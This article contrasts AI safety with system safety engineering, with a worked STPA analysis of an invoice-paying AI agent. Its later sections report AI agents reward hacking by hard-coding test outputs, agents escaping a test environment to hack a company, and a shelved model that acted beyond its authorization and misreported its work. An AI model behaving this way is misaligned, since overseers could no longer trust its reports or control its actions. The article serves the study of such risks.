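# AI safety and system safety engineering: how they differ, and what the difference means for national safety bodies

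## Background: safety engineering, AI safety and the public bodies concerned

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. System safety engineering is an older discipline that grew out of military missile programmes. Its practitioners look for the dangerous states that a whole installation can reach, and design, operate and manage the installation to avoid them. Practitioners in the two fields mean partly different things by "safety".

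A safety engineer usually asks whether a system in use can get into a state where people could get hurt. Many AI safety researchers also worry that software may choose a harmful action even when it is working perfectly. The difference matters outside the two professions mainly because governments have begun to write "AI safety" into laws and the names of public bodies. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the engineering charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes AI safety as a disputed and still evolving concept.

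### The basic terms

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any product or use. An AI system is a model together with the software, people, procedures and surroundings involved in its use. The same language model can be part of two different systems, such as a homework helper and a hospital's triage desk. Lawmakers make a similar distinction, though their definitions of a system don't always include people. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a proposed US bill text, defines a model as a component of an AI system, and a system as software, hardware, a tool or a service that runs wholly or partly on AI.

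*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as ISO/IEC Guide 51, provides a common vocabulary for engineers who write standards. ISO and IEC, the two international standards federations, confirmed it in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. System safety engineers usually narrow "hazard" to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions, a definition that is more useful for software.

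Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. If the operator of a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse halves its speed, a worker has more time to step aside and a collision does less damage, so the risk falls even though the robot's cameras work no better.

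Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a particular context, given its current values. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, if expectations rise or better protection becomes affordable. Some risk always remains, so the guide tells standards writers to use "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

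In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025), a safety engineer at the University of York, extends the definition to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because this definition ties safety to use, an unused model is neither safe nor unsafe under it.

Reliability is a narrower idea. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) defines it as the probability that a component's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions, and distinguishes it from safety. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US national standards institute, also has separate entries for "reliable" and "safe". A reliable program can still cause harm if its specification is wrong.

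### Where the two traditions come from

Rigorous safety engineering dates mostly from the years after the Second World War. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes several traditions. Civil aviation engineers give each component a reliability target, chosen so that the whole aircraft meets the failure rate required by the regulator. Nuclear engineers rely on several independent barriers and on the option of shutting the reactor down. Both industries change their designs slowly, learn from each accident and are tightly regulated. Both also focus on component failure, so the reliability-based approach to safety is well established in engineering.

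Missile builders could not work that way, because their designs were new each time and they had few chances to test them. On the Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for a particular part, and problems where the parts met went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests. One accident involved a silo elevator whose designers had chosen its counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to be fired. During a test, the crew had to lower a fuelled missile back down. The drive held until the last five feet, when the missile fell and destroyed the silo.

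The Air Force had blamed pilots for most of its aircraft losses, but its missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced a large share of the missile losses to faults in design, operations and management. The Air Force published the first military specification on system safety in 1962, and its Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contract included a formal system safety programme. The Department of Defense issued a standard for the whole department, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969, according to the cover of the revised edition, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). NASA adopted much of the approach after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

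AI safety began as speculation about machines that did not exist. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that humanity might not survive one. From 2000 onwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute on the subject, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the worry as one about goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system tasked with making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, even though nothing in the system is broken. Researchers came to call this problem alignment, and they call a model misaligned when its behaviour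 serves aims other than those its developers or users intended.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned to the machine learning of the day. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary and tended to make the discussion imprecise, so they wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results.

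Their running example is an office cleaning robot with five ways to go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It disables its own vision, because its reward depends on finding no mess.
- It throws away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because its owners cannot check every item.
- It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet while it is still learning.
- It carries office habits onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

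The problems of the vase and the disabled vision come from a badly written objective, which a better learner would only pursue more effectively. In the factory floor example, the objective may be right but the robot's training too narrow, which is close to what an engineer would call unreliability. The founding agenda of modern AI safety thus included both kinds of problem under one name.

### An exchange between engineers in 2018

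In November 2018 a member of the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, posted a link to an AI safety researcher's website. In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018), a professor at Bielefeld, quoted the site's agenda. Its short-term items included data poisoning, uninterpretable models and bias. The medium-term items included supervising systems that learn from rewards and preventing unwanted side effects, and the long-term aim was to align superintelligent machines with human values. Ladkin saw no connection between this list and injury or damage, the ordinary concerns of safety, and wondered whether the agenda was really about reliability.

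The complaint was a fair reading of the quoted passage but less fair to the research behind it. Amodei and colleagues had described a smashed vase and a shorted socket two years earlier, and both are property damage in Guide 51's terms.

Another member, Olwen Morgan, objected that engineers would have to build up experience of what can go wrong with AI before they could do anything about it. Ladkin disagreed and pointed to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Under that standard, an engineer puts the neural network in a specific place in a specific system and shows that the resulting risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the engineer removes the network or reduces the risk some other way.

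Ladkin thought that a network whose training was finished might pass such a test in an aircraft, and mentioned an MD-11 that NASA and Boeing had flown with neural-network controls. A network that kept learning in flight could not pass, because airworthiness rules demand evidence that risks are as low as one in a billion. Morgan (2018) replied that AI's great strength is finding solutions that people miss, and that it can in the same way create risks that nobody suspects. Hazard analysis depends on identifying failure modes beforehand, so an unsuspected one undermines the method.

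Walter (2018) gave the most direct answer to Ladkin's question two days later. He had read a database of AI solutions to set tasks and noticed that none of them had broken an explicit rule. "They definitely seem to be reliable," he wrote. The gaps were in the rules and the simulated environments. Matthew Squair called this the Monkey's Paw problem, in which you get what you specified and not what you wanted. He recalled Leveson's advice to judge safety against what people desire, because a specification can always be wrong. Alexander (2018) added that researchers at the AI company DeepMind already called these the "revealed" and the "ideal" specification, and that the gap between them was not limited to machine learning or even to software.

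So the engineers on the list arrived at the AI researchers' concern independently and found it in their own literature. Machine learning changes how a gap in the specification comes to light. In conventional software, the gap can remain harmless until a chance combination of events exposes it. A learning system searches through possible solutions, and its search tends to find gaps that make the task easier.

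### Three views of the main risk

Ladkin's question offers two boxes, safety and reliability, and the thread needed a third.

According to the reliability view, the main risk from AI is that systems fail to perform as specified. For example, a camera might miss a pedestrian, or a chatbot might recommend the wrong dose of a drug. People who hold this view want better data, more testing and backup components.

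In the system view, the main risk comes from the whole arrangement of technology, people and organisations, even when no part fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, takes this view and criticises AI safety work for focusing too narrowly on the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real deployments to find what the original framework leaves out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that alignment is not a safety property, because developers' intent is a requirement like any other, and a system can meet it and still injure other people.

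People who hold the decision view think the main risk comes from capable models that choose harmful actions or help people who intend harm. They doubt that established methods will be enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the usual reason, which is that software safety engineering assumes that people explicitly programmed the control structure, whereas a neural network learns its own and stores it in numbers that nobody can readily interpret.

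Observers often group these views into two. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), contrasts technical approaches, which aim at systems that are reliable, secure and behave as instructed, with sociotechnical ones, which examine the setting in which people use the system. This puts reliability and obedience in the same group, although they call for different tests. A robot may fail to detect a person, while an agent may break into a computer because the break-in is useful, and a sharper camera would not stop the agent. Each view is a claim about where most of the danger lies, so someone can hold one and still accept that the other dangers exist.

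### What a legislator has to settle

Researchers can define "safety" loosely, but legislators must specify which harms count, what the law regulates, and what powers its enforcers have.

The UK government has taken AI safety to cover both accidental and deliberate harms, while Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) noted that a narrow definition might leave out biased decisions. The system view favours regulating the deployed system, in its particular hospital or warehouse, and the decision view favours regulating the model, preferably before anyone deploys it. The European Union's AI Act covers both, with very different duties for each, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls the distinction somewhat artificial. A regulator's powers depend on which of the two it regulates. A deployed system has an operator whom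 an inspector can visit and order to stop. The first signs that a model makes harmful decisions may appear only in its developer's test environment, and an authority with no right of entry there has to rely on what the developer reports.

Two kinds of public body work on these problems. A sector regulator has legal powers over safety in one industry, such as nuclear power, aviation or road vehicles. An AI safety institute tests and studies advanced models, usually without the power to compel or forbid anything. Some institutes, including Britain's, now have "security" in their names.

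### Four cases

Four cases separate the three views better than definitions do.

**Case A.** A warehouse robot fails to detect a worker and injures them. Everyone calls this a safety accident. The reliability view focuses on the missed detection. The system view also covers the robot's speed, the aisle layout and why the worker was there. The decision view adds little, since the robot would have stopped if it had detected anyone.

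In Case B, a benefits-scoring model works as specified, and so counts as reliable, but wrongly refuses eligible people. The fault is in the specification, or in an office that gives refused applicants no working way to appeal. Whether this is a safety matter depends on the definition of harm. Going without food or medicine is an injury to health, but a lost payment is not obviously an injury to health, property or the environment.

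**Case C.** An agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) enters a computer system without authorisation to finish its task, and nobody is injured. Rough recounts a real incident of this kind from the summer of 2026, when agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face. On the decision view, this is a central example of danger. An engineer using Guide 51 can identify a hazard here more easily than a harm.

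**Case D.** A person who intends harm asks a model for help with a weapon, and the model complies. Habli would class unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event, which puts this case outside safety engineers' usual work. Guide 51 does require standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the term refers to misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and the examples include children and elderly users. Someone who deliberately seeks help with a weapon does not fit that description well.

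## Why safety engineers separate safety from reliability

System safety engineers do not equate safety with reliability. To them, a system isn't safe just because its parts rarely fail and it has spares. Fowler and Pierce, in *Safety Engineering*, find that common practice in some industries, encouraged by their standards, does treat safety as fundamentally a matter of reliability, which they think is far too narrow. If safety engineering dealt only with breakdowns, any harm from software that works as specified would be a new problem for a new field.

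Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." It is not sufficient because a chemical plant can reliably make its product year after year while leaking toxic material into the surrounding area.

The plant's specification should arguably have forbidden leaks, and a leaking plant would then count as unreliable, but somebody still has to discover that the specification needs the prohibition. Leveson therefore distinguishes requirements, which come from the plant's mission of making chemicals, from constraints, which limit how it may carry out that mission.

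An old railway signal shows why reliability is not necessary for safety. Weights on the signal's arm made it drop to "stop" if the cable that worked it snapped, so a bad cable delayed trains but didn't cause a collision. The arm's pivot still had to move freely, so safety depended on some parts working, but engineers designed the signal so that the cable wasn't one of them.

Safety and reliability can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the damage worse.

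### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as an example of an accident in which no part failed. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (Albee, Battel and colleagues, 2000) gives the results of the official investigation.

The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement tended to set off a false touchdown signal. In tests the false signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count as one.

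The mission's engineers had a safeguard against this. Their system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height they later changed to 40 metres. But the requirement did not mention false signals, and engineers left it out of the more detailed software specification. They kept another requirement, to start reading the sensors early so that the processor's workload would stay constant, a precaution learned from other missions.

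According to the investigators' reconstruction, the software stored a false touchdown signal at 1,500 metres and never cleared it. At 40 metres it checked for faulty sensors, but the false signal had already stopped, so the sensors passed. Because the sensors had passed and the touchdown was still stored, the software shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres a second.

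The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* calls it the most probable cause. The review board's findings, as they appear in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, include other plausible causes, such as a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. But the flaw certainly existed. A test engineer working on the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. The fix was one line of code to reset the stored signal.

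Testers had tried the original software with a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software had correctly ignored that sensor. But they had not prepared for a working sensor that gave a brief, normal but misleading signal. The redundant sensors increased the risk, because a false signal from any of the three legs was enough to cause the failure.

Leveson says that the legs and the software both performed as specified. The software did meet its own specification, but that specification omitted a sentence from the higher-level requirements. The investigators call the flaw a software error, which is also reasonable. Either way, a more reliable sensor would still have reported the false landing.

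Leveson makes a much broader claim in a column for Communications of the ACM, where she says that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has looked at came from faulty programming of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her claim is partly true by definition, because a determined reader can trace almost any bug to something the requirements left out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) offer some independent support in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reporting that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. But aircraft makers pay for slow, expensive checking. Ordinary business software gets far less, so coding errors may matter more there.

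### Safety as an emergent property

Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to a whole system and not to any single part. Leveson gives the example of an apple's shape, which means nothing at the level of the apple's cells. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it will be connected to. A gun is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but it is more dangerous in the mall. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe on that rocket, but led to an explosion when engineers reused it on the Ariane 5.

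Engineers therefore can't show that a system is safe by assessing each component in isolation and adding up the results. Aviation regulators already work on this basis. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US authority certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

### STAMP: accidents as a loss of control

If accidents can happen without a failure, engineers need another way to explain them. Investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of events, and they have some choice about where it begins. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But the outside handle could appear to be in the right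 position even when a handler had not closed the door properly. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces a safety constraint, such as "the engines must stay on until the lander reaches the ground". A physical barrier or a controller can enforce a constraint. The controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, and it needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a representation of what it controls. Engineers call this representation the process model. It may be as simple as one stored value or a pilot's idea of how high the plane is, and the term is unrelated to AI models.

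Many accidents begin with a wrong process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the lander's loss this way. Vibration in the legs produced false feedback, which led the computer's process model to show the lander on the ground, and the computer gave a command that would have been right after landing. People make the same kind of error. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge thinking that the bow doors were shut, because he could not see them from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The doors were open, and 193 people died.

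Controllers also form a hierarchy. Legislators constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, and managers constrain operators, and each level reports to the one above. A person can therefore do a job well and still make the whole system less safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how, before the Columbia accident, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a space station milestone, while managers maintained that safety came first. Staff could reliably meet the deadline by neglecting safety.

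### STPA: a hazard analysis of an agent that pays invoices

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply STAMP before anything has gone wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps that analysts use to derive constraints.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices as they arrive by email, check them against orders and tell the bank to pay. An accounts clerk must approve invoices over £10,000.

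The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. The company could lose money it can't recover, or a supplier could go bankrupt because it wasn't paid. (Leveson counts financial losses as accidents, even if nobody is injured.) They then define the hazards, which are states the company can prevent: money is on its way to someone who isn't owed it, or a valid invoice is unpaid after its due date. "The agent makes a mistake" is not a hazard in this sense, because many mistakes cause no loss and some losses involve no mistake.

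Next they draw the control structure. The finance director sets the payment limit, the clerk approves large invoices, the agent sends payment orders, and the bank carries them out. The bank's confirmations, the agent's daily summary and suppliers' complaints go back the other way as feedback. The drawing alone may expose a problem. Here, the agent can also edit the file of suppliers' bank details, because someone wanted to save the clerk some typing, and nobody is notified when the file changes.

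The analysts then look for circumstances in which each command in the drawing would be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities, which the table applies to the agent's command to pay.

| How a command can be unsafe | The command "pay this invoice" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | The agent leaves a valid invoice unpaid |
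| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The agent pays into an account whose details have changed without confirmation |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The agent pays before the warehouse has recorded the delivery |
| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps paying monthly instalments after the contract has ended |

In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. For the payment into a changed account, one scenario is that a fraudster sends a copy of a real supplier's invoice with new bank details. The agent reads it accurately, updates the file and pays the exact sum owed. Its process model is wrong only about who owns the account. The bank's confirmation doesn't reveal the error, because it shows that the money has left but not who received it. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power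 plant had a similar problem when a signal showed that power had reached a valve, but the valve had not moved.

Other scenarios involve people. The clerk may approve two hundred invoices a day from a screen that shows only names and amounts, or the finance director may have doubled the limit to clear a backlog. Analysts can easily miss these scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because new practitioners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

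The analysts can now write constraints:

- The company must not pay into a changed account until someone has confirmed the change by phoning a number already on file.
- The agent must not have permission to edit bank details.
- The clerk's screen must show old and new details side by side.

The bank could enforce the first constraint by refusing any account not on a list the agent can't alter. This is sturdier than telling the agent to be careful, just as a cabinet door that breaks the circuit when it opens is sturdier than a sensor and a program that cut the power. None of the constraints requires a more accurate model. But the phone call takes time, which makes late payment more likely, so the company has to decide how much delay it will accept.

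The drawing is a weak point when the controller is an AI agent. A program that runs a thruster has a handful of commands, and an analyst can go through them all. An agent with an email account can do far more than anyone would think to draw. It might ask a supplier to resend a £14,000 invoice as two smaller ones to avoid waiting for the clerk. The table would not prompt an analyst to consider this, because it starts from commands already in the drawing. The company can reduce the number of possible actions by stopping the agent from sending email, but the agent will then be less useful.

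### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and applies them to AI:

1. Reliable components do not make a safe system. Developers should look for hazards in the whole arrangement, including where the data come from and who acts on the output.
2. Chains of events do not explain accidents adequately. Designers should set constraints on people and organisations as well as on technology.
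3. Probabilities may be a poor way to express safety. Training a model to maximise a score can make dangerous outputs rarer but can't rule them out, so the system needs other safeguards.
4. Operators' errors are a product of their surroundings. Designers, operators and the people affected need compatible ideas of how the system behaves.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe. A hazard analysis should include the software and the suppliers and cloud services on which it depends.
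6. Systems drift towards higher risk. Their owners need audits, incident reports and investigations to notice the drift.
7. Blame gets in the way of learning. Staff need to be able to report problems without fear.

One of Dobbe's cases illustrates the lesson about operators. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators identified the driver's role as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessments, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency, problems that replacing the driver would not have fixed.

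A Dutch case resembles the benefits-scoring model of Case B. Authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families went deep into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe finds fault with every part of the control loop, from illegitimate inputs to the absence of safeguards. He argues that if the process model had covered the effects of a false accusation on a family's finances and health, its designers could have written constraints to prevent them, including a proper way to appeal.

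This is easier to see in hindsight. STPA starts from a list of losses, and officials intent on catching fraud might have listed only the money that fraud costs. Dobbe acknowledges this difficulty. He warns that such methods impose power relationships of their own, and wants vulnerable people to have a say in the process.

He also concedes that AI's flexibility makes process models and control structures hard to formulate. He calls large language models "unsafe by design", partly because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. Nobody may be able to write adequate safety requirements for everything a language model can do, but the company can write them for paying invoices and have the bank enforce some of them. This conclusion seems better supported than a literal reading of "unsafe by design", which would mean that the company should never have bought its agent.

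### What the system view already covers

A machine can follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm. Members of the System Safety mailing list found this idea in their own literature, though people often credit AI safety researchers with discovering it. The idea applies to the lander, the invoice agent and the benefits model of Case B.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. This example also fits Leveson's scheme. "Clean the office" is a requirement, "don't break anything" is a constraint, and the designer wrote down only the requirement. The scheme also covers operators who trust automation too much and companies that let their precautions lapse under pressure to save money, both of which were problems before machine learning.

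System safety engineers can even deal with controllers that have their own aims, if those controllers are people. Leveson mentions one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, which is that when investment banks went public, the risk passed from the people taking it to shareholders who had little control over them. She wants accident models to include the goals and motives behind human behaviour. The software controllers in her examples only follow rules that programmers wrote, and they cause accidents when the rules are incomplete or the inputs are misleading.

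## Harmful decisions by models that have not malfunctioned

The Mars lander cut its engines because of rules that programmers had written, and an engineer could fix them with one line of code. A trained model has no such line. Its developers choose the training data and a way to score the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numbers until it scores well. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, treats the training data as the model's real specification and considers the idea of a fault inside such a component contestable.

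So a model can do damage even though an engineer examining it would find nothing broken. People who hold the decision view call this a harmful decision. Regulators and their advisers have warned against language that makes software sound like a person, so the term needs a definition that avoids such language.

### What counts as a decision

A decision here means choosing one of the available actions based on inputs and an objective, which doesn't require consciousness or understanding. A chess program makes a decision when it picks a move, and so does a thermostat when it turns on the heating. The thermostat has only two actions, and its maker can say exactly when it will take each, while an agent that can type commands into a computer has more possible actions than anyone could list.

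The word "objective" is harder to define because there are usually two objectives. One is the aim the developers have in mind. The other is the aim the model's behaviour serves, which observers can only infer by watching the model in many situations. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in offices where all the rubbish is on the floor and everything on the floor is rubbish. The robot may learn to clear floors rather than to remove rubbish. Its behaviour would look the same in those offices, but it would also clear away a handbag that someone had put on the floor.

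A harmful decision is different from a plain error like the one in Case A, where the warehouse robot's inputs showed an empty aisle and it took the right action for an empty aisle. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a more capable model with the same objective would do less harm. It would if the harm came from an error, but it might do just as much harm, or more, if the harm came from a harmful decision.

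This test has a weakness, since a more capable model may also be better at working out what people meant. But a model can have the relevant rule in its instructions and still break it.

### Four kinds of harmful decision

In the simplest case, a model competently pursues the wrong objective. A hospital might use a model to minimise the average wait for surgery, and the model might keep postponing the few patients who need very long operations. A better optimiser would postpone them more consistently, so the hospital has to change the objective.

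A model can also pursue the right objective by unauthorised means, as in Case C, where the agent carried out a break-in to complete a legitimate task. Several real intrusions in 2026 followed this pattern. Distinguishing unauthorised means from wrong objectives is useful in practice because a system's owner can block the means without changing the objective. For example, a company can take away an invoice agent's permission to edit bank details. In theory, a developer could write every prohibition into the objective, and the break-in would then count as pursuing a wrong objective.

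The third kind is an unjust judgement about a person, such as the benefits model's refusals in Case B. Injustice can also overlap with error. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. More representative training data might fix that system, but would not help the applicants in Case B while the specification stayed the same. The FAA treats the pilot example as a safety matter but wider social effects as outside its remit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object that AI safety researchers often treat work on bias as marginal to their field, although it too aims to prevent harm.

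The last kind is deception of overseers. A model deceives in the functional sense if it gives its overseers a false picture and selects that output because the false picture serves its objective. The second condition excludes the "hallucinations" that Adelard describes, in which a language model produces plausible but wrong text. Nobody can observe the reason for an output directly, but testers can check whether false reports become more common when an accurate report would hinder the task. It would be a warning sign if the agent in Case C listed every step of its work except the break-in. Deception is especially serious for system safety engineers because their controls depend on feedback. A supervisor who receives false reports has a wrong process model, just as the lander's computer did.

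Case D is misuse, because the harmful aim comes from the person who asks for help with a weapon, and without that person there would be no harm. The model still makes a decision, since it could have refused, and its developer may well have trained it to refuse. But a model that did what its user wanted would be no safer here.

### Early statements of the idea

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author Joshua Fox argued against trying to build ethical machines. They thought it was misguided to treat machines as moral agents or to give them rights, and called instead for a science of safety engineering for intelligent agents. They borrowed the term "safety engineering" but little of the engineers' method. Leveson puts constraints around a controller, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox wanted the machine itself to have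 human-friendly values, and wanted proof that it would keep them even while rewriting its own program.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a reason to expect harm from machines with no malicious goals. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the argument, AI systems will become more agentic as they become more capable, meaning roughly that they can take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Money, electricity and computing power help with almost any distant goal, so systems with very different goals will all tend to gather resources, which people also need. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The argument depends on machines having goals that persist across situations, and how far training produces such goals is an open question.

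In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought the idea closer to ordinary engineering by tracing "unintended and harmful behavior" to poor design. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot disables its own vision and so earns its reward in a way its designer never intended. In another, the robot causes an accident with a wet mop, which is closer to an error because it hasn't yet learned the danger of putting the mop in an electrical outlet. Grouping both under "poor design" suits a researcher looking for causes, but a safety inspector needs to distinguish them, because training the robot to use a mop safely wouldn't stop it from disabling its vision.

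### Experiments on cheating among agents

The best recent evidence about unauthorised means comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it.

Suppose a correct program returns 7 for some input, and the faulty test expects 8. An honest agent could submit the correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. The instructions forbade adding a line that returned 8 for that one input. Vaid counts this as cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

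Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, even though this record was still empty.

Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, an ordinary and accurate statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That sentence was enough to produce the first cheats. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

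Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

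Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating must depend heavily on the task.

The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline percentages mostly reflect that model's behaviour. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Nobody was hurt. A wrong answer to a programming exercise is not a hazard, but a wrong answer would be one if the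 faulty test were a safety check and the agent were writing software for a machine.

Even so, these agents did not malfunction in any ordinary sense. Their instructions included the rule, and most of them could follow it when working alone. A more capable programmer would not have helped, because no correct program could pass.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could do more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

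The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining the decision. She said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays the Journal's account, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had or hadn't done.

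The first group of problems fits the description of unauthorised means. The inaccurate reports may be deception or error, since a model can summarise a long job badly without gaining anything from it. The press accounts give no rates and don't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports were deceptive or how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard.

The improvement in laziness may have contributed to the overreach, since a model that gives up less easily will more often reach the limits of its permission. This is a guess, and progress on one doesn't have to make the other worse. OpenAI had earlier described GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor, as both better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The episode does show that a developer held back a commercially valuable model because of the actions it selected. A reliability test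 that measured only how often the model finished its tasks might have supported releasing it.

### The objection to the word "decision"

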